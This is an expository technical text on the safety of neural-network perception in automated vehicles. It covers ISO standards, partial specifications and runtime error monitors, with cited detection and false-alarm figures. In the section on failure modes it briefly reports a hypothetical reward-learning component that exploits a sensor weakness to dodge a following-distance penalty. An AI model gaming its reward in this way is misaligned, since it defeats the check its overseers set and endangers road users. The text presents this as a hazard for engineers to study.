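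Replacing missing or implausible sensor data is dangerous when the replacement shows an empty road that is no longer empty. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers about 7 meters in half a second. If five camera frames are missing over that time and the software repeats the last good one, a child can run 1.5 meters from behind a parked car into the lane while the stored image still shows free asphalt. A filter for implausible values can cause the same error even when no data is missing. An object that suddenly appears 12 meters away does not fit the previous frames, so a filter that smooths out such readings would replace the true measurement with the earlier empty road.

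Zeros carry a similar risk. Many systems map their surroundings as a grid of cells. If 0 means "free", a cell that the software has never filled, or that a hardware fault has set to zero, looks the same as open road. An empty list of detected objects is just as ambiguous, because it can mean that nothing is there or that the detector has crashed.

Developers can avoid this confusion by giving "unknown" a separate value from "free", and by marking each replacement value as an estimate and storing its age. The planning software can then treat an unknown cell as possibly occupied and slow the vehicle before it reaches that cell.

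## Why errors of learned components are hard to foresee

A correcting code works because engineers know in advance which codewords are valid and how bits usually fail. But for a neural network that detects pedestrians, no one can list the correct output for every possible image or predict which images the network will get wrong.

Engineers often call learned components unpredictable, a word that covers at least five separate problems, which require different remedies. They do not mean that the outputs are random. The weights stay fixed after training, so the same image produces the same output, apart from small rounding differences.

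### What "less predictable" can mean

One problem is that learned components lack a complete specification. Salay and Czarnecki compare the requirements "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" and "detect obstacles within 10 meters". They think engineers could specify the obstacle requirement precisely and program it with lidar or radar. But no list of conditions covers every pedestrian, because some use wheelchairs, some have lost an arm and some are half hidden behind a van. The training set does not complete the specification, since it contains right answers only for its own images.

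Wrong outputs can also occur when no part is broken. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, describe a car that lets its driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is traveling on a similar road next to a motorway, and its perception software wrongly places it on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something, even though a diagnostic test of the chips and the program would have found no fault.

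A network can also be very confident when it is wrong. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) gives the example of pedestrians floating in mid-air, which a network may report with high confidence although they are physically impossible. This is partly because of how classifiers usually compute confidence. The last step raises the number *e* to the power of each class's score and divides each result by their sum. Scores of 6 for "traffic sign", 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "car" become 99.1%, 0.7% and 0.2%. These percentages show how far one class is ahead of the others, and they add up to 100% even if the object belongs to none of them, so an overturned trailer may be classified as a traffic sign with 99% confidence.

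Small changes in the input can cause large changes in the output. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the strong nonlinearity that makes networks useful. Pavlitska and colleagues describe a sticker on a vehicle that makes a network detect an empty road. Even a plain weighted sum can be this sensitive if it has enough inputs. Suppose the score for "pedestrian" adds up 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score increases it by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5, which would eliminate the sign's lead in the previous example. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by about 0.05, so testing with ordinary camera noise would not reveal the weakness.

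Finally, retraining can change a component's behavior. Salay and colleagues point out that training can produce a different result even when the training set is unchanged, and that the results may differ greatly in structure while behaving similarly. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task, also changes the weights, and Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) conclude in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that it makes all earlier validation obsolete. Suppose a manufacturer adds images of snow to the training set and retrains its pedestrian detector. The old version missed 100 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 80. If the old version detected 30 of those 80, the new one has 30 new errors even though it misses fewer pedestrians overall, and engineers cannot find those errors by reading the changed weights as they would read changed lines of code.

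### How much of ISO 26262 remains usable

Salay and Czarnecki (2018) quantified part of the problem. They single out two obstacles: the specification is missing, and people cannot follow how a network arrives at its output (lack of interpretability). For each obstacle, they asked which verification and testing methods in Part 6 of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 would still work. Verification here means checking a design or its code against the requirements, for instance by inspection, and testing means running the software.

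They calculated a score for each ASIL *a*:

S(*a*) = Σ C(*m*) × R(*m*, *a*) / Σ R(*m*, *a*)

The sums run over all methods *m* of one type. C is 1 if the method remains usable and 0 otherwise. R is 2 if ISO highly recommends the method at that ASIL and 1 if ISO recommends it. For example, if a table has two highly recommended methods and one recommended method, and only one of the highly recommended methods remains usable, the score is 2/5 = 0.4. Salay and Czarnecki then averaged the scores over the four ASILs. The scores hardly differed between ASILs.

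| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the software | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, about half of the methods are unusable, because a tester who does not know the right output cannot judge the actual one. A lack of interpretability hardly affects testing, since a tester needs only inputs and outputs, but it rules out three quarters of verification methods, including walkthroughs, in which colleagues go through the code step by step.

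A perception network usually has both problems, but Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that case. A method that can still be used despite both problems must also be usable despite each one separately, so the combined scores can be at most 0.26 and 0.52. The scores count recommendations and do not measure how many errors each method finds, so losing three quarters of the verification methods could remove more or less than three quarters of the protection.

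If developers can find fewer errors before a vehicle is sold, handling them on the road matters more. Salay and Czarnecki are much more optimistic about this handling, judging that the mechanisms in the 2011 edition can in general work as well for learned components as for programmed ones.

| Method | Verdict for learned components | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Static recovery | applicable | developers build it into the software platform that runs the network |
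| Graceful degradation | applies equally well | none |
| Independent parallel redundancy | applicable | the paths use different kinds of model or different training data |
| Correcting codes for data | applies equally well | none |

They are more guarded about error detection. Range checks and monitoring of the program's sequence work as before, and diverse design works if the models or training sets differ. Plausibility checks, detection of data errors and external monitoring can catch only errors that violate a partial specification, a set of conditions that every correct output must meet. This restriction also affects the handling methods, although their assessment of those methods omits it.

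### An argument against the verdict

The objection to the favorable verdict on error handling has three premises and a conclusion:

- Error handling acts only on errors that the system has detected.
- To detect an error, the system needs a standard of correctness.
- Perception has no complete standard of correctness.
- Therefore the system never handles some perception errors.

It is not quite true that handling requires detection. Range restriction and voting can both contain an error without detecting it. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, who describe how BMW and its partners assured the safety of an automated driving system for motorway traffic jams, give the example of a car that brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Since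 so few misses leave the true rates uncertain, Werling and colleagues estimate the probabilities of a miss as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake only if two or more sensors miss:

*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

That is about one encounter in 91,000, and the car never has to identify which sensor failed. But this figure holds only if the sensors fail independently. If heavy spray blinded two of them together in just one encounter in 10,000, the car would fail to brake at least nine times as often as calculated. Voting therefore weakens the premise only for errors that the sensors make independently.

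Some errors can also be detected without a standard of correctness. Salay and colleagues suggest running two pedestrian recognizers with different models and training sets, and treating disagreement as a sign of a possible error. If only one reports a pedestrian, the system needs no definition of a pedestrian to conclude that one of them is wrong. However, this comparison cannot identify which one is wrong or detect a mistake that both make.

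Other sensors can reveal a learned component's error only if they measure the property it got wrong. Suppose a camera network mistakes a pedestrian at the curb for a traffic sign. Lidar detects an upright object 1.8 meters tall, and radar shows that it is stationary. Both measurements fit a pedestrian about to cross as well as a sign, so comparing them with the camera's output does not reveal the error.

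People can recognize a pedestrian in an image but cannot write down the standard they use. Salay and Czarnecki note that a reviewer can spot bad logic in a pedestrian classifier without a specification, provided the classifier is interpretable. Such review helps during development and after a crash, but no reviewer can check every image while the car is moving.

### Partial specifications

It is hard to dispute that perception has no complete specification, but a partial one can still catch many errors. Salay and Czarnecki define a specification of a function F as a precondition and a postcondition. Whenever an input I satisfies the precondition, the pair (I, F(I)) must satisfy the postcondition. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each permitted input, while a partial specification may allow several. Unlike a training set, it applies to an unlimited number of images.

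The conditions for a yes-or-no classifier, such as one that recognizes pedestrians, are either necessary or sufficient. Every pedestrian meets a necessary condition, such as Salay and Czarnecki's example of being less than 8 feet (2.44 meters) tall. Anything that meets a sufficient condition is a pedestrian, and their example is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright. Both kinds of condition hold only with high likelihood. Salay and colleagues had set the height limit at 9 feet a year earlier, so the exact figure is a matter of judgment.

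Necessary and sufficient conditions catch opposite errors. The height rule exposes a false alarm if the network reports a pedestrian 3 meters tall, perhaps a figure on a billboard. It cannot reveal that the network missed a real pedestrian, because it restricts only what the network may call a pedestrian. That error, usually the more dangerous one, would violate the sufficient condition. But to check that condition, a program must recognize legs, arms and heads, which are as hard to specify as pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest instead describing bodies by their movable parts, in a form that people can inspect, though developers would still have to train part of that description from examples.

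Even the height rule relies on perception. The software estimates an object's height from a camera image by multiplying its distance by its height in pixels and dividing by the focal length, also in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person who is 18 meters away and fills 100 pixels is estimated to be 1.8 meters tall. If the software overestimates the distance as 27 meters, the estimate rises to 2.7 meters, and a filter based on the 8-foot rule would delete a real pedestrian. It is therefore safer for the software to treat an object that violates the rule with caution than to ignore it.

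Salay and Czarnecki also use the rule in this cautious way. When the network's confidence is low, their fallback classifies anything under 8 feet as a pedestrian. The car then brakes for some mailboxes, but it handles uncertain cases safely. The fallback does not help when the network misclassifies a pedestrian as a sign with 99% confidence.

Partial specifications can also describe how the output should respond to changes in the input. A pedestrian remains a pedestrian if the image moves one pixel to the right, so a correct classifier F satisfies F(g(I)) = F(I), where I is the image and g is the shift. Salay and Czarnecki call such a change an invariant and give snow and lighting as further examples. If the classifier's answer changes with the shift, one of the two answers must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. Other rules come from context, for instance that a human figure in a store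 window may be a mannequin.

A bolder approach replaces the requirement with one that engineers can specify completely. In Salay and Czarnecki's "safety envelope", a programmed component detects obstacles of any kind, and the car avoids them all. The learned component only improves the driving within these limits. This works well for objects already in the car's path. It works less well for the pedestrian at the curb, because the car needs to distinguish a pedestrian, who may step into the road, from a sign, which will not. They also mention the case where the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to identify which is a person.

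A narrower conclusion still holds after all these replies. The system does not handle an error that satisfies every rule, appears in every source that could contradict it and stays within the limits of the envelope. How often such errors occur is an empirical question that cannot be settled by argument. The 2018 verdict is also compatible with this conclusion, since "applicable" means only that developers can build a method around a learned component, even if the method is never triggered.

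### Is machine learning the cause?

Salay and colleagues argued in 2017 that learned components have special faults, such as defects in the training set, but no special failure modes. Any such fault produces an incorrect output for some input, which is also how most ordinary software fails. They concluded that ISO 26262's existing recommendations for analyzing failures apply.

Describing a network's error as "incorrect output" is correct but not very informative. To choose a response, engineers need to know whether the network misses an object, detects one that isn't there or puts one in the wrong place. Salay and colleagues describe new hazards in the same paper. For example, a component that learns by collecting rewards might learn to avoid the penalty for following too closely by exploiting a weakness in its sensors, so that they no longer register the short gap. They trace this to a fault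 in the reward, so it still falls within the standard's scope, but few engineers would look for it in a programmed cruise control.

Nolte and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty comes from the open world, in which developers cannot foresee every situation, and that this affects every automated driving system, whether learned or programmed. They are disputing the safety researcher Philip Koopman's slogan "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". The "Vee" is the usual development process, in which engineers refine requirements into code and then test in stages, from the code back up to the requirements.

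Their example is a pedestrian who is about to step out between two parked vehicles. The car follows its lane too fast to stop in time because the developers never specified hidden areas in which a pedestrian might be standing. A planner written entirely by hand would drive just as fast if its specification had the same gap. Machine learning matters in this example only when the developers close the gap. For a programmed planner they add a rule, and for a learned one they also need training data with labeled hidden areas.

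Two of the five problems also affect programmed software. The missing specification comes from the task, so programmed perception has that problem too. Programmed software can also produce wrong outputs without a broken part, as when a hand-written radar filter discards stationary objects to suppress reflections from bridges. The other three problems, unfounded confidence, sensitivity to tiny changes and shifts after retraining, belong mainly to learned components. Programmed software can also be sensitive, since a rule to brake below 25 meters gives different results at 24.99 and 25.01. But an engineer can read that threshold in the code and test on both sides of it, and can't find such thresholds by reading the millions of weights in a network.

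BMW's experience gives Nolte and colleagues some support. Werling and colleagues found that their statistical methods largely applied whether or not a component was learned, though learned components needed extra care over problems such as overfitting, in which a network captures accidental details of its training data. This evidence comes from one system with a narrow ODD, traffic jams on motorways at up to 60 km/h, where fewer unforeseen situations arise than in a city.

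### Insufficient outputs in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448, the 2022 standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, centers on functional insufficiencies, which can lie in the specification or in the performance. An insufficiency causes harm only when a triggering condition occurs. In the example of the parked vehicles, the insufficiency is that the specification does not cover hidden areas, and the triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. Developers look for these combinations, improve the function or restrict its use, and repeat this until the remaining risk is acceptable. They continue to look for new combinations after the car is on sale.

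The two standards can treat the same event differently, as the example of the hands-off car shows. Abbaspour and colleagues rate the unintended activation at severity S2, exposure E2 and controllability C2. These ratings add up to 6, so the function gets no ASIL under ISO 26262. ISO 21448, however, requires an assessment of the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero. Developers who take the missing ASIL to mean that a component is harmless would skip this assessment.

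Werling and colleagues explain why a separate treatment seemed necessary. ISO 26262 is based on the idea that developers resolve every error they identify. A requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 meters, with a distance error of at most 1 meter, does not fit this idea, because intensive testing will always reveal violations that developers can make rarer but not eliminate. Werling and colleagues nevertheless criticize the separation, because keeping two sets of documents consistent takes extra work and ISO 21448 remains vague about how to turn an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into a figure for each component.

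In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. PAS stands for publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full standard. For learned components, the document adapts ISO 26262 to handle malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to handle functional insufficiencies. Its scope therefore covers three sources of risk: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. A causal model helps developers trace an insufficient output back to its source and derive requirements from it.

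Annex C, a "gap analysis" of about seven pages, adapts ISO 26262 to machine learning. In ISO's draft of August 2024, it covers system development (Part 4 of ISO 26262) and, at greater length, software (Part 6). The annex is informative, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. ISO also declined to prescribe detailed product properties, reasoning that applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast. Developers must instead build a safety argument for their own system. The document provides for a retrained network to be validated and approved again before it returns to the road.

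Abbaspour and colleagues give an example of requirements derived in this way. The software that decides whether the car is inside its ODD must compute a confidence value at least five times a second. If the value falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds. The confidence value turns a vague insufficiency into a signal that error handling can use. This fails, however, if the software mistakes the neighboring road for the motorway with 95% confidence.

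They allow one false classification in ten hours of driving, which is one in 1,000 kilometers at 100 km/h. Their example of an acceptable risk is one undesired event in a million kilometers, so other measures in the car would have to keep 999 of every 1,000 false classifications from leading to such an event.

Most assessments since 2025 describe ISO/PAS 8800 as useful but incomplete. Pavlitska and colleagues find its guidance on risks specific to machine learning the most comprehensive, but conclude that the existing standards together do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks. Werling and colleagues object that developers are supposed to start from performance targets for the learned component, although neither of the older standards provides a method for deriving them for a car whose driver is not watching the road. Nolte and colleagues find the same gap between the analysis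 of the vehicle and the analysis of the network. Without a target for the network, developers cannot say how many of its errors the other error-handling measures have to catch.

ISO has begun to replace the document with a full series of international standards and registered the first parts on October 7, 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is to contain general requirements for any kind of AI, which later parts can refine for machine learning. Its scope no longer lists insufficiencies, systematic errors and hardware errors separately and refers only to "AI errors". The definitions will be in *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, where ISO will have to decide whether missing a pedestrian counts as an AI error when no fault caused it.

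## Detecting errors of learned components while the vehicle drives

Hardware checks such as checksums can detect a flipped bit, but not a pedestrian that a learned component has missed. To detect such errors during the trip, developers add a monitor, which checks the learned component and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a mistake. Monitors for ordinary software apply fixed rules to events such as a program crash. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) argue in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that predicting a neural network's mistakes is a different kind of task, because the network's own probabilities do not reliably indicate when it is wrong.

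Three figures describe a monitor's performance. The detection rate is the share of errors that set off an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of error-free checks that set off an alarm, where a check usually covers one camera or lidar frame. The warning time runs from the alarm to the dangerous event. Most monitors compare a score with a threshold, so developers can always raise the detection rate by accepting more false alarms. The detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate.

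### Rules about the output

The simplest monitors compare a learned component's output with a partial specification. Some rules can be checked on a single frame, such as the rule that pedestrians do not float in mid-air. Pavlitska and colleagues make such plausibility checks on perception outputs a safety goal.

Other rules compare successive frames. If the software places a cyclist 3 meters further left than a tenth of a second earlier, the cyclist would have to be moving sideways at 108 km/h, so at least one of the positions is wrong. A pedestrian 12 meters ahead cannot vanish between two frames without leaving the field of view or passing behind something. To check this, a program matches the objects across frames, predicts where each should appear next, and raises an alarm if it finds nothing there. This catches jumps and flickering detections, but misses objects that the network never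 detected, because there is no earlier position to predict from, and wrong labels that stay the same from frame to frame.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, built such a monitor with their Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME). Engineers write each rule in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured values may change over time, and a program generates the monitor's code from it. One of their examples is:

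G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8))

G means "always" and F[0, 0.1] means "at some moment within the next 0.1 seconds". So whenever an object classified as a pedestrian is less than 30 meters away, the network's confidence must exceed 0.8 within a tenth of a second. The monitor stores the recent confidence values and raises an alarm if none of them exceeded 0.8 in that time.

Yang and Wang tested FAME on a camera network in the CARLA simulator. Their rule required a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of the frames in which a pedestrian was within a 30-meter cone ahead. They simulated 100 ordinary runs and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network failed the requirement in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor raised an alarm in 29 of those, or 93.5%. In one of these runs, a low sun saturated the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the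 network missed a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs.

The test shows that a monitor checking a readable rule can flag some otherwise silent errors in less than 0.1% of the computing time the network needs. It is much weaker evidence about detection rates on the road, because Yang and Wang identified failures by the same rule that the monitor checks, so the high detection rate is largely a result of the test's design. In the two runs that the monitor missed, the network had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the rule applies only to objects classified as pedestrians. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that a true pedestrian must never be labeled a statue. But a car could not evaluate this rule, because the true identity of each object is available only in the simulator.

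Yang and Wang observed no false alarms in 100 runs with clear visibility, but they calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% per run (at 95% confidence). If each run lasted a minute, that would be about two false alarms an hour. They tested one network with one kind of rule and do not report warning times.

They also suggest using ASIL decomposition to pair an ASIL D network with a monitor developed to ASIL B. That seems doubtful, because a monitor that reads only the network's list of pedestrians cannot detect a pedestrian missing from that list, and so cannot satisfy the safety requirement by itself.

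### Comparison between sensors

A second sensor can reveal an object that the camera network missed. For example, a program can group neighboring lidar points into obstacles and raise an alarm when an obstacle in the vehicle's path is missing from the network's list of objects. This check works without a definition of a pedestrian, but it doesn't catch wrong labels.

The comparison also needs a tolerance, because sensors measure at slightly different moments. When a vehicle drives toward a stationary object at 30 meters per second, the object is 1.5 meters closer for a sensor that measures 50 milliseconds later. A monitor that tolerates this difference will also miss 1.5-meter position errors.

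Microphones can add information that cameras and lidar lack, such as the sound of an approaching vehicle that is still hidden from view. In *Evidence of Absence* (2026), an existing sound classifier detected every hidden vehicle, on average 2.29 seconds before it came into view, but produced 350 false alarms per hour of hazard-free recording. A new decision method reduced these to 107 per hour, but detected only 88% of the vehicles and shortened the average warning to 1.69 seconds. The figure of 107 is uncertain (95% interval 19 to 214) because it is based on about 11 alarms in only about six minutes of hazard-free recordings.

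### Uncertainty estimates

Another approach is to measure how much the output depends on accidents of training. In a deep ensemble, developers train several copies of a network on the same data from different random starting weights and compare their answers. Suppose five copies compute these steering angles:

| Situation | Steering angles in degrees | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
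| Sunny road | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.06 |
| Snow at night | −4, 3, 8, 1, 2 | 2.0 | 3.8 |

The average is the same, but the large spread in the snow is a sign that the training data did not determine the answer. Monte Carlo dropout is a variant that needs only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons, normally only during training. If it stays on during the drive, the program can run the same image through the network 32 times and measure the spread of the 32 slightly different answers.

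In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested both methods on a steering network in the Udacity simulator. Their data contained 265 failures in which the car left the track because of bad weather, darkness or faults they had deliberately introduced into the network. The table gives the average detection rate and, in brackets, the share of alarms that were correct.

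| Method | 1 second before the failure | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 networks | 100% (100%) | 99% (100%) | 84% (89%) |
| 5 networks | 100% (81%) | 97% (81%) | 84% (71%) |
| Dropout, 32 repetitions | 98% (39%) | 95% (38%) | 83% (34%) |

These results are excellent, but the task suits the method because snow changes the whole image and the network always produces its single output. When a network misses a pedestrian, it produces no output for that pedestrian, so a monitor has no uncertainty to measure. The copies in an ensemble also share their training data, so all five may give the same wrong answer.

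Another obstacle is that five copies of a large perception network would need about five times the computing power of one. The steering network was so small that five copies needed only 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Some monitors use out-of-distribution detection, which checks whether the input resembles the training data and ignores the output. A common tool is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Developers train it on the same images as the driving network. It reconstructs familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction triggers an alarm. A simpler method records the smallest and largest value of each neuron in one layer during training and raises an alarm when a value falls outside its range. These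 limits are similar to those in range restriction.

In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) conclude that traditional image checks are good at finding sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but not at finding new kinds of object. Autoencoders are better at recognizing unusual content.

But an unusual input is not the same as a wrong output. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make the distinction precise. Let *f*(*x*) be the network's answer to input *x* and Ω(*x*) the correct one. The network's scope is the set of inputs it gets right:

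D = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

A perfect monitor would raise an alarm for exactly the inputs outside D. An out-of-distribution detector instead raises one for inputs from outside the training distribution, so it can both raise false alarms and miss errors. A network may detect every pedestrian in the first snowfall it encounters, which makes an alarm about the snow false. It may also miss a pedestrian in dark clothes on an ordinary street at dusk without triggering an alarm, because the training data contained thousands of such streets.

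Guérin and colleagues tested how many of a network's errors a perfect out-of-distribution detector would catch. They could simulate such a detector because they knew where each image came from. The tests used small standard image collections, two network designs and 27 sets of unusual images. When the unusual images showed classes that the network had never learned, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, even though every answer to such an image is wrong. The missed errors were all on ordinary images. For blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated images, the detector caught a smaller share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

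A newer audit supports the same conclusion with driving images, which the earlier work did not use. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) examined a network that plans a path directly from camera images. They counted a frame as bad if the planned path differed from the human driver's by more than 2 meters on average over three seconds, or hit someone whom the human driver's path avoided. They measured monitors by the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. Monitors that scored novelty in the network's internal image features reached between 0.50 and 0.53, little or no better than guessing. For another network, which draws a map of the lanes, novelty reached 0.73. How well novelty detects errors evidently depends on the task, so developers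 have to test it against actual errors.

### Monitors trained on past errors

Developers can train a monitor to predict errors by giving it examples of them. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati did this in *TRIM* (2026) for a lidar network that detects road users. Their monitor uses summary statistics of the network's internal values, such as averages and maxima, over four successive frames. They tested it on 6,019 frames of real driving from the nuScenes data set. In 15% of these, the network missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 meters ahead.

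When set to catch half of the frames with errors, the monitor also raised false alarms on 24% of the frames without errors. When set to catch 95%, it raised false alarms on 76%. At two frames a second, even the lower rate means a false alarm about every two seconds. The monitor performed only slightly worse when predicting misses 1.5 seconds ahead, but this doesn't show that it gives 1.5 seconds of warning, because the network may already have been missing the same object. Yatbaz and colleagues describe the monitor as a supporting signal, not a standalone alarm. The network's own confidence was worse than guessing at identifying frames with errors, probably because these frames contain more objects, and one of them usually has high confidence.

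A monitor can also predict collisions instead of detecting the errors that lead to them. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) connected Baidu's driving software, Apollo, to the CARLA simulator. Their monitor reads the messages from perception, prediction, planning and control and estimates whether a collision will happen within three seconds. With its threshold set to target a false alarm rate of 5% per frame, it recognized 47% of the dangerous frames when other vehicles cut in on a highway and 76% at an intersection. With a target of 1%, it recognized only 18% and 54%.

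| Monitor | Detection rate | False alarms | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Wang, output rule | 29 of 31 failed runs | none in 100 ordinary runs | not reported |
| *Evidence of Absence*, microphones | 88% of hidden vehicles | 107 an hour | 1.69 s on average |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, internal values | 50% of bad frames | 24% of good frames | mainly current errors |
| Cheng and colleagues, highway | 47% of dangerous frames | 5% of safe frames (target) | at most 3 s |
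| Cheng and colleagues, intersection | 76% of dangerous frames | 5% of safe frames (target) | at most 3 s |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other because detecting a failed run, a missed object and an approaching collision are different tasks. The two studies that count false alarms per frame report rates far too high for use in a car.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better monitor would produce mostly false alarms, because dangerous errors are rare. Suppose a monitor checks the output 10 times a second and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. An hour contains 36,000 checks, which gives 36 false alarms. If a dangerous error occurs once in 100 hours and the monitor catches 95% of such errors, those 100 hours contain 3,600 false alarms and on average 0.95 real ones:

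P(error | alarm) = 0.95 / (3,600 + 0.95) ≈ 1/3,800

Only about one alarm in 3,800 is real. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 3.8 million checks.

Researchers include many errors in test sets, so a larger share of a monitor's alarms is correct in tests than would be in ordinary driving. At the intersection in the *EvoEye* experiment, 52% of the test scenarios ended in a collision, and 56% of the alarms were correct. If dangerous frames were a thousand times rarer and the monitor performed exactly as before, only about 0.1% of its alarms would be correct.

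### Several alarms in a row

Reacting only after several alarms in a row can reduce false reactions. However, successive frames show nearly the same scene, so a reflection that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another in the next. Three false alarms in a row are therefore likely to occur more often than if the alarms were independent. In that case, the probability would be 0.001³, or one in a billion, which corresponds to about once in 28,000 hours.

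Suppose each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another in the next frame. The 36 false alarms an hour then form 7.2 groups, averaging five frames each. The probability that a group lasts at least three frames is 0.8² = 64%, and the probability that it lasts at least ten is 0.8⁹ = 13%.

| Alarms required in a row | False reactions per hour, independent frames | False reactions per hour, correlated frames | Added delay | Distance at 30 m/s |
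|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 7.2 | none | none |
| 3 | 0.00004 | 4.6 | 0.2 s | 6 m |
| 10 | practically none | 1.0 | 0.9 s | 27 m |

When frames are correlated, requiring three alarms removes only about a third of the false reactions. Requiring ten removes most of them, but the vehicle travels 27 meters further before it reacts. Even then, only about one reaction in 100 would be to a real error, assuming the monitor still caught 95% of the errors.

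Filtering alarms over time would probably not be enough, because alarms about real errors are also intermittent. When Cheng and colleagues required ten alarms in a row instead of one, the share of highway collisions that their monitor detected in advance fell from 81% to 35%. Filtering can still be worthwhile. In *LSRE* (2025), it reduced false alarms during 30 minutes of normal simulated driving from 8.29% of frames to 0.98%, though at 10 frames a second that is still about 350 frames with false alarms an hour.

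The delay uses up part of the fault-tolerant time interval, and fractions of a second matter. In the highway simulations in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead temporarily disappeared from the perception output. Disappearances of more than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking by 0.6 seconds on average and led to collisions in 27% of the runs. A monitor that checks 10 times a second and needs five alarms would confirm such an error only after it had lasted 0.4 seconds.

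### What an unreliable alarm can justify

How strongly the vehicle should react depends on the probability *p* that the alarm is real, the harm *B* that a reaction prevents if it is, and the harm *C* that the reaction causes if it is not. Reacting is worthwhile if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. If only one alarm in 3,800 is real, an emergency stop would have to prevent about 3,800 times as much harm as a needless one causes. It is hard to argue that it would on a highway with a truck close behind. Slowing down gently delays the vehicle by a few seconds and rarely endangers anyone, so a much less reliable alarm can justify it.

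At 36 false alarms an hour, a vehicle that slowed down for every alarm would do so needlessly every 100 seconds on average, and passengers would probably not put up with that for long. Slowing down makes sense when the monitor has detected fog or glare, which last for a while and affect everything the camera records, but it helps less when a pedestrian is already 12 meters away. The monitor in *TRIM* flags a whole frame without identifying the missed object, so the planning software could not determine which object to brake for.

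Developers who connect a monitor to the emergency brake have to keep it from braking on weak evidence. The system in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) requires consistent evidence from consecutive scans, because a false stop interrupts the planned motion. In simulated encounters with crossing traffic, it braked needlessly in 1.12% of the 71,497 safe cases, but failed to brake in 24% of the avoidable collisions. These results are defensible for a last resort, since the main driving system should handle a vehicle that stays visible for several scans, but they would be poor if the monitor were the only protection.

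### When the monitor is itself a learned component

Many of these monitors are themselves neural networks. One objection is that if developers cannot specify or fully test the original network, they cannot specify or fully test its monitor either, and a monitor for the monitor would have the same problem. Ferreira and colleagues note that safety monitors have traditionally been reliable because they are simple. They also warn that an autoencoder can add its own bias if it generalizes differently from the network it checks.

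Advani and colleagues found such a bias in their audit. A small learned monitor that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path achieved an AUROC of 0.92 at predicting when the planned direction would be wrong by more than 10 degrees. But the driving command alone, such as "turn left", achieved 0.80, because these errors mostly happen in turns. Among sharp curves, every monitor they tested performed close to chance, which suggests that the monitors had largely learned to recognize curves.

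One approach is to detect errors with programmed rules, as in FAME. Engineers can read and test these rules, but the rules take the learned network's output as input, so they can miss an object that the network failed to detect. Rules that work directly on lidar points do not depend on that output, but they cannot check the network's labels.

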